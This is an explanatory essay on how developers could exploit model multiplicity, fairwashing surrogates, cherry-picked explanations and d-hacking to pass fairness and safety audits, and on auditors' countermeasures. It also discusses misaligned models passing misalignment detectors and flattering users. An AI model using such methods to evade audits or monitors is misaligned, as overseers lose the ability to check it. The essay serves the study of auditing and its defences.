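# Could developers exploit model multiplicity to pass safety audits selectively?

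## What model multiplicity is, and what choosing among models does to an audit

Model multiplicity is the existence of several models that perform about equally well on a task but behave differently in other respects. A training procedure adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit the training examples. One complete execution of this procedure is a training run. Two runs that differ only in some small way, such as the order of the examples, can produce models that get the same score on a standard test but differ in whether they approve a particular loan applicant or help with a particular dangerous request.

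An audit is an outside check on a model or the company that makes it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe it as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's records, technologies and claims, intended to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Auditors often examine whichever model the developer gives them, so a developer with twenty candidate models, any of which it could submit or release, can choose which one is audited. It could submit the best-behaved model, or it could look for one that passes the audit but keeps the behaviour the auditor wanted to exclude. The question is how far multiplicity makes the second option possible.

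### Where equally good models come from

In *Statistical Modeling*, an essay on two schools of statistics, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the phenomenon its best-known name, the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. His simplest case was a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from several others. Choosing five variables from 30 gives about 140,000 possible equations, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables matter. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains what this meant for Breiman's opponents, who hoped to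 find the model that generated the data. They had no way of telling which of the equally good models it was.

Starting weights are only one source of multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) treats every decision a developer makes after settling what to predict as a point where different models can result. These decisions include which features of a case go into the model, which examples go into the training set, and which class of model to use. Developers also set hyperparameters, which are settings of the training procedure such as how far each step moves the weights. Another source is the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the training data. *From Decisions to Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2026) reports that among the random elements of training, data order has the dominant effect on fairness.

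*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts such decisions by what the developer knows about their effects. An intentional choice aims at a known result, as when a developer adds a penalty for biased predictions. A conventional choice follows habit. An arbitrary choice, of which the random seed is the standard example, has effects that nobody can predict before training and testing the model. Real decisions mix all three. In an audit, arbitrary choices deserve the most suspicion because developers don't have to justify them. A developer can train and test models with seeds 16 and 17, then choose seed 17 knowing exactly how their results differ. The choice is then deliberate, but the training code looks the same as if the developer had picked the seed without testing.

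To speak of equally good models one has to say how equal. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, define the Rashomon set as

R_ε = {f : L(f) ≤ (1+ε)L*}

Here f is a model and L(f) is its loss, which measures its errors on held-out data (data the developer kept out of training). Lower loss is better. L* is the loss of the reference model, the best performer. The analyst chooses the tolerance ε (epsilon), and the braces and colon mean "the set of all f such that". If the reference model has a loss of 0.200 and the tolerance is 1% (ε = 0.01), the set contains every model with a loss of 0.202 or less.

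A single loss figure is not enough to describe a good model, and Ganesh and colleagues allow for several performance measures, each with its own tolerance. Under their definition, two models exhibit multiplicity when they agree within tolerance on all of those measures but differ by more than a stated threshold on another. For a language model, the performance measures might be scores on coding and reasoning tests, and the other measure might be the share of harmful requests the model carries out. An audit with a pass mark in effect adds another performance requirement. This shrinks the set of acceptable models, but behaviour that nobody measures can still vary.

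*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Ganesh, 2023) compared 65 image classifiers that predict the perceived gender of a face and differ in seed, hyperparameters and architecture. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy on the faces of older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those two figures match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the group was probably tiny, and part of the range may be due to which photographs happened to be in the test set. For Asian faces of all ages, the spread was 3.24 points, still nearly three times the spread in overall accuracy, and the seed mattered more than any hyperparameter.

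Multiplicity can grow even as models become more accurate. Developers gain accuracy by making models more complex, and a more complex model is more sensitive to the random choices in its training. In theory there is a single best predictor for a given task, and Black and colleagues prove that models converge on it as their error approaches the minimum, but they point out that real models are far from that limit. Their argument concerns classifiers, which sort cases into fixed categories. It is a reason to expect multiplicity in language models too, but it doesn't provide an estimate of its size.

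### What an auditor gets to see

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, an auditor might send a language model a few hundred harmful requests and count how many it carries out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes wider kinds of access. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further to bring out dormant capabilities. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

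The meaning of "white-box" varies, which matters when a company announces that it has undergone a white-box audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code in white-box access but typically not the training data, whereas Chou and colleagues use the term for audits with full access to code and data. In the broad sense, a white-box audit gives auditors access to the model's weights, code or training data.

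Even broad access can leave an auditor uninformed about how the developer selected the model. An auditor who has the chosen model's weights, code and data can rerun the training and, as Chou and colleagues note, get an identical fit, but still learn nothing about the candidates the developer trained and rejected. A log of training runs or the internal test results for the rejected models would show them. Both are outside-the-box material, so the auditor has to know to ask for them, and then has to trust that the log is complete.

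Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures a system's properties, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. The claim "We trained three candidates and submitted the first" needs verification, and testing the submitted model cannot settle it. They also grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out material deception only at the fourth. As of January 2026, the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible, and the best current practice was at the first. Selection is difficult even for this scheme, because it need not involve deception in the ordinary sense. If the auditor doesn't ask how many candidates there were, everything the developer says can be true.

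### Selection and the tricks it resembles

Selection means choosing one candidate after seeing how the candidates behave, then submitting and deploying that same model. It differs from substitution, in which a developer shows the auditor one model and deploys another. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes substitution by a platform that keeps one model for its users, recognises the auditor's queries, and answers those from a manipulated model. The analysis assumes that all the queries arrive in one batch and that the platform can tell them from ordinary traffic. Substitution is harder when the queries arrive one at a time.

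Substitution can also occur when a company sells access to a language model through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the company's servers. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a seller who bills every request as a call to one model but answers some of them with another, typically cheaper model. An auditor with a copy of the advertised model can compare its outputs with what customers receive. A crude test would wrongly flag honest sellers, however, because they also run the model in configurations that differ from the auditor's. This approach cannot detect selection, because the audited model and the deployed model are the same.

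A developer can also edit the weights of a finished model to change a particular output. Chou and colleagues call this hard manipulation, and they call selection among defensible modelling choices soft manipulation. Black-box queries reveal neither, but access to the training code and data reveals hard manipulation, because an auditor can use the code to recover the original, unedited model.

Finally, a developer can keep the same model and choose how to measure fairness so that the model looks fair. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to do this. The developer can keep one fairness metric and try it on many attributes of the people in the data until some comparison looks fair. This is a form of p-hacking, the practice of running many statistical tests and reporting the one that came out well. The developer can also try different metrics until one gives a favorable result. An auditor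 can prevent both by fixing the metric and the groups beforehand, but this doesn't prevent selection, in which the developer searches over models while the metric and groups stay the same.

In their review, Ganesh and colleagues use the term "hacking metrics" for searching for models that satisfy the letter of a test. They argue that the danger arises when regulators reduce a broad principle such as fairness to a specific benchmark. A developer can then search the Rashomon set for a model that meets the benchmark without upholding the principle, and they cite studies that did this with explanations of a model's decisions and with fairness scores. They also note that this can happen by accident, because a team that always keeps the model with the best score will overfit to the metric.

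### Picking the best of twenty

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much of a good audit result can be luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally capable candidate models. Each has a true violation rate, which is the share of all relevant harmful requests it would carry out. These rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The auditor sends each model 400 randomly drawn prompts and passes it if its measured rate is 3% or less, meaning at most 12 violations.

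The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that the audit stays fixed, and that the developer can privately run the audit, or a faithful copy, on every candidate. Each candidate gets its own random draw of prompts. If all twenty were tested on the same 400 prompts, their scores would share some of the chance variation, and the developer would gain less by choosing among them.

With 400 prompts, the measured rate for a model whose true rate is 5% has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.09 points. The variance from this sampling error adds to the variance in true rates across candidates, so the candidates' measured rates have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.09²), or about 1.85 points. The 3% limit is 1.08 standard deviations below the mean. A developer with one candidate therefore has about a 14% chance of passing, while a developer with twenty has about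 a 95% chance (1 − 0.86²⁰) that at least one passes.

The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the best candidate's measured rate will be about 5 − 1.87 × 1.85, or 1.5%. True differences between candidates account for only roughly 65% (1.5²/1.85²) of the variance in measured rates, so only that share of the apparent 3.5-point improvement is real. The chosen model's expected true rate is therefore about 2.7%, and in about four cases out of ten its true rate is above the 3% limit.

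Changing the set-up separates luck from real difference:

| Candidates' true rates | Prompts | One candidate passes | At least one of 20 passes | Best of 20, measured | Best of 20, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary around 5% | 400 | 14% | 95% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Vary around 5% | 4,000 | 10% | 87% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| All exactly 5% | 400 | 3% | 49% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

If the candidates are all the same, a pass is pure luck, but selection still produces one about half the time. Fairness researchers call this kind of search d-hacking, in which the developer keeps going until some model looks non-discriminatory on the test sample, whether or not the result generalises. A larger test prevents this. With 4,000 prompts, twenty identical candidates would almost never produce a pass. But if the candidates really differ, a larger test hardly makes it harder to find one that passes, and only ensures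 that the selected model is about as good as its score suggests.

Selection therefore improves the behaviour the auditor measures, lowering the expected violation rate from 5% to 2.7%. But it can worsen behaviour the auditor does not measure. Suppose the auditor does not measure leaks of personal data, and that the leak rate also averages 5% across candidates, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two true rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. If the two rates jointly follow a bell curve, choosing the candidate with the best audit result lowers the leak rate, on average, by ρ times the real improvement of 2.3 points in the audited rate. With ρ at 1, the leak rate also falls to 2.7%. At 0.5 it falls to 3.9%, at 0 it stays at 5%, and at −0.5 it rises to 6.1%. Negative correlations are plausible, since a model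 that refuses more harmful requests may well refuse more harmless ones too.

The image classifiers offer a rough check on this reasoning. Ganesh kept only models that ranked in the top 75%, and then the top 50%, on each of four measures: accuracy on Asian faces, on a different collection of photographs, with noise added to the outputs, and under an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to fool the model. Ganesh then compared the remaining models on four measures not used in the selection, each closely related to one that was. The remaining models differed less than the full set in accuracy on the oldest age group and under a stronger attack. They differed as much as the full set on a third collection of photographs and with noise added to the inputs. The new measures were only mildly different from the originals, whereas a safety audit that covers bioweapons but not, say,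 sabotage of the user's code leaves a wider gap between what it tests and what it doesn't.

### What the developer can see, and what it wants

So far, the developer has wanted a low violation rate. Now suppose 10% of training runs produce a model with a hidden fault, and the audit catches 80% of faulty models but wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. As before, the runs are independent and the audit is fixed. Whether the audit misses one faulty model also doesn't affect whether it misses the next.

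Suppose a developer cannot tell which of its models are faulty, and each time a model fails the audit, it trains and submits another until one passes. Of 1,000 training runs, 100 produce faulty models, 20 of which would pass, and 900 produce sound models, 855 of which would pass. The probability that the released model is faulty is therefore 20/875, or about 2.3%. The probability is the same for a developer whose first model passes, so repeated attempts do not make a released model more likely to be faulty.

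A developer who can detect the fault and wants it will keep training models until a faulty one passes the audit. Only 2% of training runs produce such a model, so the search takes 50 runs on average. If the developer has a private copy of the audit, the auditor sees only one submission, which passes. If every test has to go through the auditor, the developer will submit only the faulty models and will need five submissions on average to get one through. An auditor who tracks failed submissions should ask why there were four in a row.

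A developer could also favor a faulty model without intending to, and this may be the more likely case. Say it trains 20 candidates, discards those that fail the audit, and releases whichever of the rest earns the most. Nobody at the company is looking for the fault, but the fault, perhaps a habit of flattering users, increases earnings. If any faulty candidate that passes will earn more than all the sound ones, the company releases a faulty model with a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, which is some fourteen times the blind developer's figure.

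Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have argued mostly about the developer who cannot see the fault. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, posted on the Alignment Forum in March 2025, Matt MacDermott supposes that 90% of the available training ideas produce a misaligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails ends up with an aligned one half the time, because prior odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 give even odds. If the developer instead builds the test into the training objective, the chance of alignment probably stays at 10%. This is because MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a neighbour that is just as misaligned but passes, and that is close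 enough for training to reach.

MacDermott offers that last figure as an intuition about how training behaves, while the 50% follows from the set-up. The post also concedes that developers rarely draw at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which moves them some way from redrawing towards training on the test. A hyperparameter search guided by audit results could therefore have a higher chance of releasing a faulty model than the 2.3% that assumes blind redrawing. A weak test helps little in any case. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%.

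A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the assumption that training runs are independent. It argues that one team's runs share people, data and ideas, so each failure is evidence that the whole approach is bad. In the invented example above, suppose the 10% means that one recipe in ten always produces the fault and the other nine never do. A developer who sticks with one recipe and retrains until a model passes now releases a faulty model 10% of the time, the same rate as with no audit, because even the bad recipe eventually passes, on average at the fifth attempt. If the developer switched recipes after each failure, the figure would again be 2.3%. The reply also argues that training on a test can be the better option if it makes sound models more common by a larger factor than it weakens the test.

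Cost also limits the search. In the reply's scenario, each training run costs $10 billion, and a company might discard several before giving up on its approach. At that price, a developer could not afford to search over 50 complete runs, whereas someone building a credit-scoring model can do so in an afternoon. Developers of language models have cheaper ways to get candidates. They can repeat only the later stages of training, which shape how the model responds to requests, or pick among checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. These candidates share most of their training history, so twenty of them offer less choice than twenty independent runs. Both calculations therefore probably overstate how much a given number of candidates would help the developer of a large model. The size of the overstatement depends on how much safety behaviour varies among such candidates.

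### The same search with better aims

Black and colleagues present multiplicity as an opportunity before they turn to its dangers. If equally accurate models differ in fairness or robustness, a developer can pick the fairer or more robust one without losing accuracy, while a developer who looks only at accuracy leaves those properties to chance. The same applies to safety. In the calculation with twenty candidates, keeping the one with the lowest measured violation rate cuts the true rate by almost half with no loss of performance, and a ban on selection would forbid this too.

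American law arguably requires lenders to search for less discriminatory models among equally accurate ones. Under the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group is unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need that the lender cannot reasonably achieve by less disparate means. An equally accurate model with smaller disparities seems very much like such a means. Black and colleagues conclude that multiplicity creates legal risk for lenders who do not adopt the least discriminatory of the equally accurate models.

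They also describe the opposite search, in which a developer who wants to keep a disparity looks for a model that produces it by respectable-looking means, for example without using any legally protected feature as an input. They use an example from earlier work on credit scoring to show how much two equivalent models can differ. Two models make the same prediction for every case in the data, but one comes with an explanation based on gender and the other with an explanation based on income and tax payments. A rejected applicant would have grounds for a complaint only against the first.

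## Fairwashing: showing the auditor a stand-in for the model in use

Researchers first showed how a company could use multiplicity to mislead outsiders in work on explanations like the two in the credit example. A lender with a complex model may have to explain its decisions to applicants or to a regulator. It can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the complex one and present the surrogate as the explanation. Many different surrogates can imitate the same model about equally well, and *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) warned that a company could pick one that looks fairer than the model it uses. The paper defined fairwashing broadly as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. This is a form of substitution because the lender keeps using the original model.

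### Surrogates that look fairer than the original

Two numbers describe a surrogate. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the original model. Its unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of positive answers:

unfairness = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Here ŷ is the model's prediction and s is the person's group. If a model predicts a high income for 25% of men and 12% of women, its unfairness is 0.13.

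The original models in the 2019 experiments were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One forest used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year (the Adult Income dataset). The other predicted whether an offender in Florida would reoffend within two years, using a dataset that later papers call COMPAS. The researchers generated 600 candidate surrogates for each dataset, all of them short lists of if-then rules. From those that were at most half as unfair as the forest, they took the one with the highest fidelity:

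| Dataset | Forest's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran a tool that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its answers. Gender ranked second for the random forest that predicted income and last for its surrogate.

A fidelity of 74.8% means that the explanation is wrong about one decision in four, so an auditor could reasonably reject it. But better surrogates exist. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with four datasets, several kinds of original model and four definitions of unfairness. It used logistic regressions as surrogates, which add up weighted inputs to reach an answer. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the original model still matched more than 92%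 of its decisions on Adult Income and more than 81% on COMPAS.

The 2021 surrogates also did about as well on people the researchers had not fitted them to, so an auditor who tests the explanation on a new group would expose few of them. Updating the original model would not necessarily expose the surrogate either. On the Adult Income dataset, a surrogate that matched a neural network in 95% of cases also matched three other kinds of model in 93% to 95%.

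To measure the risk in advance, the researchers looked at the Rashomon set of surrogates, judging each surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how often it matched the original model's answers, instead of by its accuracy. They fixed a level of fidelity between 70% and 98% and looked for the least unfair surrogate that reached it. The risk is high if that surrogate's unfairness is close to zero, but fairwashing fails if every faithful surrogate is about as unfair as the original. The range of unfairness was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the finding that Adult Income was easier to fairwash.

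Arithmetic probably explains part of this difference. A surrogate can only look fairer than the original model by giving some people a different answer, so the unfairness it hides can't exceed the sum of its disagreement rates in the two groups. With groups of equal size and 95% fidelity, that limit is 10 percentage points. The original models in the 2021 study had an unfairness of 0.16 to 0.17 on Adult Income and 0.24 to 0.28 on COMPAS. To halve those figures, a surrogate must disagree with the original in at least 4% of cases on Adult Income and at least 6% to 7% on COMPAS. An auditor can use the same sum to limit how much unfairness a surrogate could be hiding, but the limit is often too high to be useful. At 92% fidelity it is 16 points, nearly the whole gap on Adult Income.

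Overall fidelity is therefore a weak test. In 2022 Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed comparing a surrogate's fidelity across subgroups, since large differences can suggest fairwashing. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of that work that any imperfect surrogate will show some differences. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* adds that the company knows everything this detection method relies on and can therefore choose a surrogate that passes.

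### One explanation out of many

A company can also get a convenient explanation without a surrogate. In X-hacking, named after p-hacking and explainable AI (XAI), an analyst trains many models of similar accuracy and keeps one whose explanation supports the desired conclusion, for example that gender has little measured influence in a credit model. This is a case of selection. If the company deploys the selected model, the explanation can be accurate, and an auditor who compares it with the model will find nothing wrong.

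Even a single model's decision usually has several counterfactual explanations, each describing a change that would have altered the decision. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a rejected woman to earn more and work two more years, although it would also have approved her if she had been a man. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one does better on the criterion that is supposed to decide between them, such as changing as few features as possible.

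Whether an auditor can detect this depends on access and on the provider's stated criterion for choosing explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated the best realistic case, in which the auditor has the model, the code and all the random seeds. They used a random forest on Adult Income and ten runs of a program that generates counterfactuals. The simulated provider avoided every explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status. When the criterion was the smallest overall change, the auditor could rerun the procedure and see that the provider had passed over better explanations. When the criterion was the number of features changed, many explanations tied, and the first ten cases showed nothing wrong. Eight of the first 100 cases had a better explanation than the one reported. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases would contain no such case about 43% of the time, and an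 auditor would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An auditor without the seeds can't distinguish most cherry-picking from ordinary variation. Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and the generator's seed 50 times, and ran every version with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the version with the ban changed fewer features on average, so a cherry-picker's explanations can look better than an honest provider's. An auditor who has only the explanations can do very little unless the provider has committed to a simple type of model, such as a linear one, and reports explanations that no such model could produce.

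An auditor with full access can reproduce the reported explanations and still not learn how many other runs, settings or criteria the provider tried first. A white-box audit of a model has the same limit.

### The audit as a game

An auditor can query the model directly instead of relying on explanations. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) treats this as a game. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses, but not which model of that type. The auditor sends inputs and the company answers. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to those inputs. If an answer changed, the auditor could detect it by repeating an old query. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model the company could switch to has a fairness value within ε of the auditor's estimate.

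The models that agree with all the answers so far form what learning theorists call the version space, and each answer can shrink it. In a simple example, eight loan applicants are numbered from the lowest income to the highest. Numbers 3, 5, 7 and 8 belong to group A, and the rest to group B. The lender approves applicants 4 to 8, which is three of the four in A and two of the four in B, a gap of 25 percentage points in A's favour. If the auditor knows the lender uses an income cut-off, there are nine possible rules, counting those that approve everybody or nobody. If the lender's model could be any function at all, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of answers. In the table, a positive gap favours group A.

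| What the auditor has learned | Cut-off rules left | Possible gap | Arbitrary models left | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 to +50 | 256 | −100 to +100 |
| Applicant 4 approved | 4 | 0 to +50 | 128 | −100 to +75 |
| Applicant 2 rejected | 2 | +25 to +50 | 64 | −75 to +75 |
| Applicant 3 rejected | 1 | +25 | 32 | −75 to +50 |

An auditor can identify the cut-off rule exactly with three well-chosen queries, because each answer also shows how the model treats richer or poorer applicants. If the model could follow any rule, an answer about one applicant would reveal nothing about the others.

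Yan and Zhang's best strategy picks the query that leaves the auditor with the fewest further queries in the worst case. They prove that no deterministic strategy can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries. Computing this strategy is infeasible for realistic types of model, so they also offer a faster randomised version that needs more queries by only logarithmic factors. Plain random sampling can estimate the gap to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² queries, but it doesn't protect against the company switching models later. In their example, after the auditor has queried a random half of one group, a company with a flexible enough model can still move the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

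Some of the difficulty remains even if the company never switches models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries for that case too, and the minimum depends on the complexity of what the auditor has to learn.

### Models that can fit anything

The last column of the table follows a general formula. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the model can be any function of its inputs, the range of gaps that remain possible has a width of

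2 − (q_A + q_B)

where q_A and q_B are the shares of each group that the auditor has queried. After three queries in the example, that is 2 − (1/4 + 2/4) = 1.25, the distance from −75 to +50 points. It makes no difference which applicants the auditor picked within each group, or what the answers were. No strategy, however clever, can therefore beat a random draw that takes the same share from each group. An auditor who queries 10% of both groups leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Getting it down to 0.1 would mean querying 95% of everyone. The same holds for an auditor who has no idea what type of model the company uses, since any function is then possible.

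Real models can't fit everything, but some come closer than others. Godinot and colleagues measured this capacity by how well a type of model can fit random labels. They compared 500 configurations of linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (sequences of trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones). After a random audit of 10% of the data, the range of gaps open to the company grew with capacity. For the highest-capacity configurations, the range came close to its maximum of 2 on Adult Income and on a small dataset of students' exam results.

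The configurations that predicted best on new data mostly had low capacity, at least on the two larger datasets, so a company that only wants an accurate model will usually end up with one that is easy to audit. But a company that wants a model that is harder to audit can choose a high-capacity configuration, which in most of the experiments reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Multiplicity therefore also works against the auditor by letting the company choose among similarly accurate configurations according to how hard they are to audit.

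How much could such a company get away with? Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, published in August, give a minimum. They illustrate the problem with two groups of six people. A company first approves four people in one group and two in the other, a gap of one third. After the audit it approves five and one, a gap of two thirds, without contradicting any answer it gave the auditor. In general, if the company can fit any answers, it can always increase the gap by at least

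(N − B) / s_max

or by zero if that is negative. N is the number of people whose answers the company would want to change: those it now rejects in the favoured group plus those it now approves in the other. B is the number of people the auditor can check, and s_max is the size of the larger group.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the company approves 60% of one and 50% of the other. N is then 400 + 500 = 900. Even if the auditor checks 200 people and all of them are people whose answers the company wants to change, the company can still widen the gap by 70 points, from 10 to 80. An auditor usually also wants the sample to represent the model fairly, so some checks must go to people whose answers the company had no wish to change. If the sample must contain equal numbers from both groups and show the gap to within 2 points, the possible increase rises to about 79 points.

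These figures assume that a company's model can produce any pattern of answers outside the audit. Real models can't, so when Verma and colleagues trained logistic regressions and neural networks to be as unfair as possible while keeping their audited answers, the increases stayed below the theoretical minimum. Larger audits reduced the increases further but did not eliminate them.

For a language model, the inputs are all the prompts anyone might type. An audit can test only a tiny fraction of them, so in the worst case it rules out almost nothing about a model that the developer is free to change afterwards. Testing 400 random prompts can still be a good way to estimate the violation rate of today's model, but the estimate may not hold after the developer changes it. The rule that old answers must stay the same is also harder to enforce for language models. They usually draw their outputs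 at random from a range of likely ones, so an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that a company produces and the regulator can check with little effort.

### What auditors can do with black-box access

An auditor who knows the task well can check whether the company's answers are plausible as well as fair. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, the auditor holds a private set of cases with known correct answers. A company that alters its answers to close the gap between groups will get some of these cases wrong, and too many errors suggest manipulation. The set must stay private because a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that are both plausible and fair. The method also assumes that an honest company never makes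 enough errors to arouse suspicion.

The chance of catching a manipulated model depends on δ (delta), the distance between the auditor's correct answers and the nearest set of perfectly fair ones, and τ (tau), the amount of error the auditor tolerates. If the correct answers are already perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor never catches a manipulated model, because fair answers look normal. If δ equals τ, the auditor always catches it.

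*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* also reports simulated audits on employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. The simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. With a classifier that detects smiles, the amount they could hide fell towards zero as the auditor increased the number of cases to 5,000. Detecting smiles is easy, so competent models all reach a similar accuracy and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. In the other three set-ups, the companies could still hide some difference even in the largest audits.

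It is hard to see what the private answers would be in a safety audit. The auditor knows which requests a language model should refuse, but not which ones this model refuses in ordinary use. If it refuses every harmful request in the audit, it is behaving correctly, so the auditor sees no errors that would raise suspicion.

A second source of answers can help auditors detect fairwashing when a private answer key doesn't work. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proposes comparing the answers from a platform's dedicated auditor interface, which the platform controls, with those that ordinary users get. During the 2024 European elections, such a comparison revealed discrepancies between TikTok's interface for researchers and its public one.

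The two sources don't have to match perfectly. For example, a public job-application form might not ask for gender, so the auditor has to guess it from first names. With French names, a simple rule based on the last letter was right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would then show mismatches in about 5.8% of cases, and the auditor tests whether the actual rate is too high to be due to chance. In a simulation on Adult Income, the model gave women positive answers at 24% of the rate for men, far below the 80% that the auditor required. The simulated company could pass an ordinary audit by changing 32% of the negative answers for women. The two-source test caught this 70% of the time, using 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries.

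This result assumes that the company cannot recognise the auditor among its ordinary users. It also assumes that the auditor estimates the honest mismatch rate from outside sources such as a census, since a company that supplies the figure can set it high enough to cover the manipulation. Under those conditions, the approach carries over to language models fairly well. An auditor could send the same prompts through the access provided for the evaluation and through an ordinary customer account. Random sampling and the instructions and filters that products add would make honest mismatches common, so the auditor would need many prompts to find a small difference.

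Sometimes the evidence is a sample of decisions that the company picked itself. Aïvodji and colleagues cite 2020 work by Fukuchi and colleagues showing that a company can stealthily bias such a sample to make its model look fair. If the auditor has a second sample that the company had no part in choosing, the auditor can compare the two with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of records could plausibly come from the same population. The auditor can fix the rate of false alarms in advance, but small samples will reveal only large distortions.

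### When the audited model is the deployed model

With all these methods, an auditor looks for a mismatch between an explanation and a model, between the answers given to auditors and to users, or between the model before and after the audit. A developer that trains twenty candidates, then submits and deploys the same one, creates no mismatch. The two-source test will find only the usual number of discrepancies. The private answer key will reveal nothing, because the answers are the model's real ones.

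A manipulation-proof estimate still helps somewhat here, because a candidate model can't pass by luck if the auditor can estimate the gap between men and women to within 2 points. But the guarantee covers only that gap, and the same model may treat older applicants far worse than the other nineteen would have.

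## Fairness tests passed by choosing the model or the data split

Even if a developer deploys the same model it submitted, the audit result may not hold up in use. This is the danger of d-hacking, the search for a model that looks non-discriminatory on the test sample. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) coined the term in *D-Hacking*, short for discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking.

Unlike p-hacking, which changes only the analysis and not the drug or diet under study, d-hacking produces a different model, which may really be fairer. D-hacking can also happen by accident, because a team that measures fairness once, on one sample, can't tell whether that sample made its model look fairer than it is.

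### Ten ways to split the data

Black, Gillis and Hall randomly split each of two datasets ten times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. One dataset held 2,754 Boston mortgage applications collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), and the other, German Credit, held 1,000 loan applicants. On every split they trained four types of model, including support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes. They used a training method meant to reduce demographic disparity, the gap between the rates at which men and women get a positive answer. The table compares the average disparity over all ten splits with the disparity on the split where logistic regression looked best.

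| Model type | HMDA, average | HMDA, one split | German Credit, average | German Credit, one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression was on average about twice as unfair as the other three models, but on one split it was the fairest. A developer who preferred it for other reasons could present that split and truthfully report that it was the fairest model there. Its accuracy would not reveal the selection, because it was similar on that split (92.56%) and on average (92.27%).

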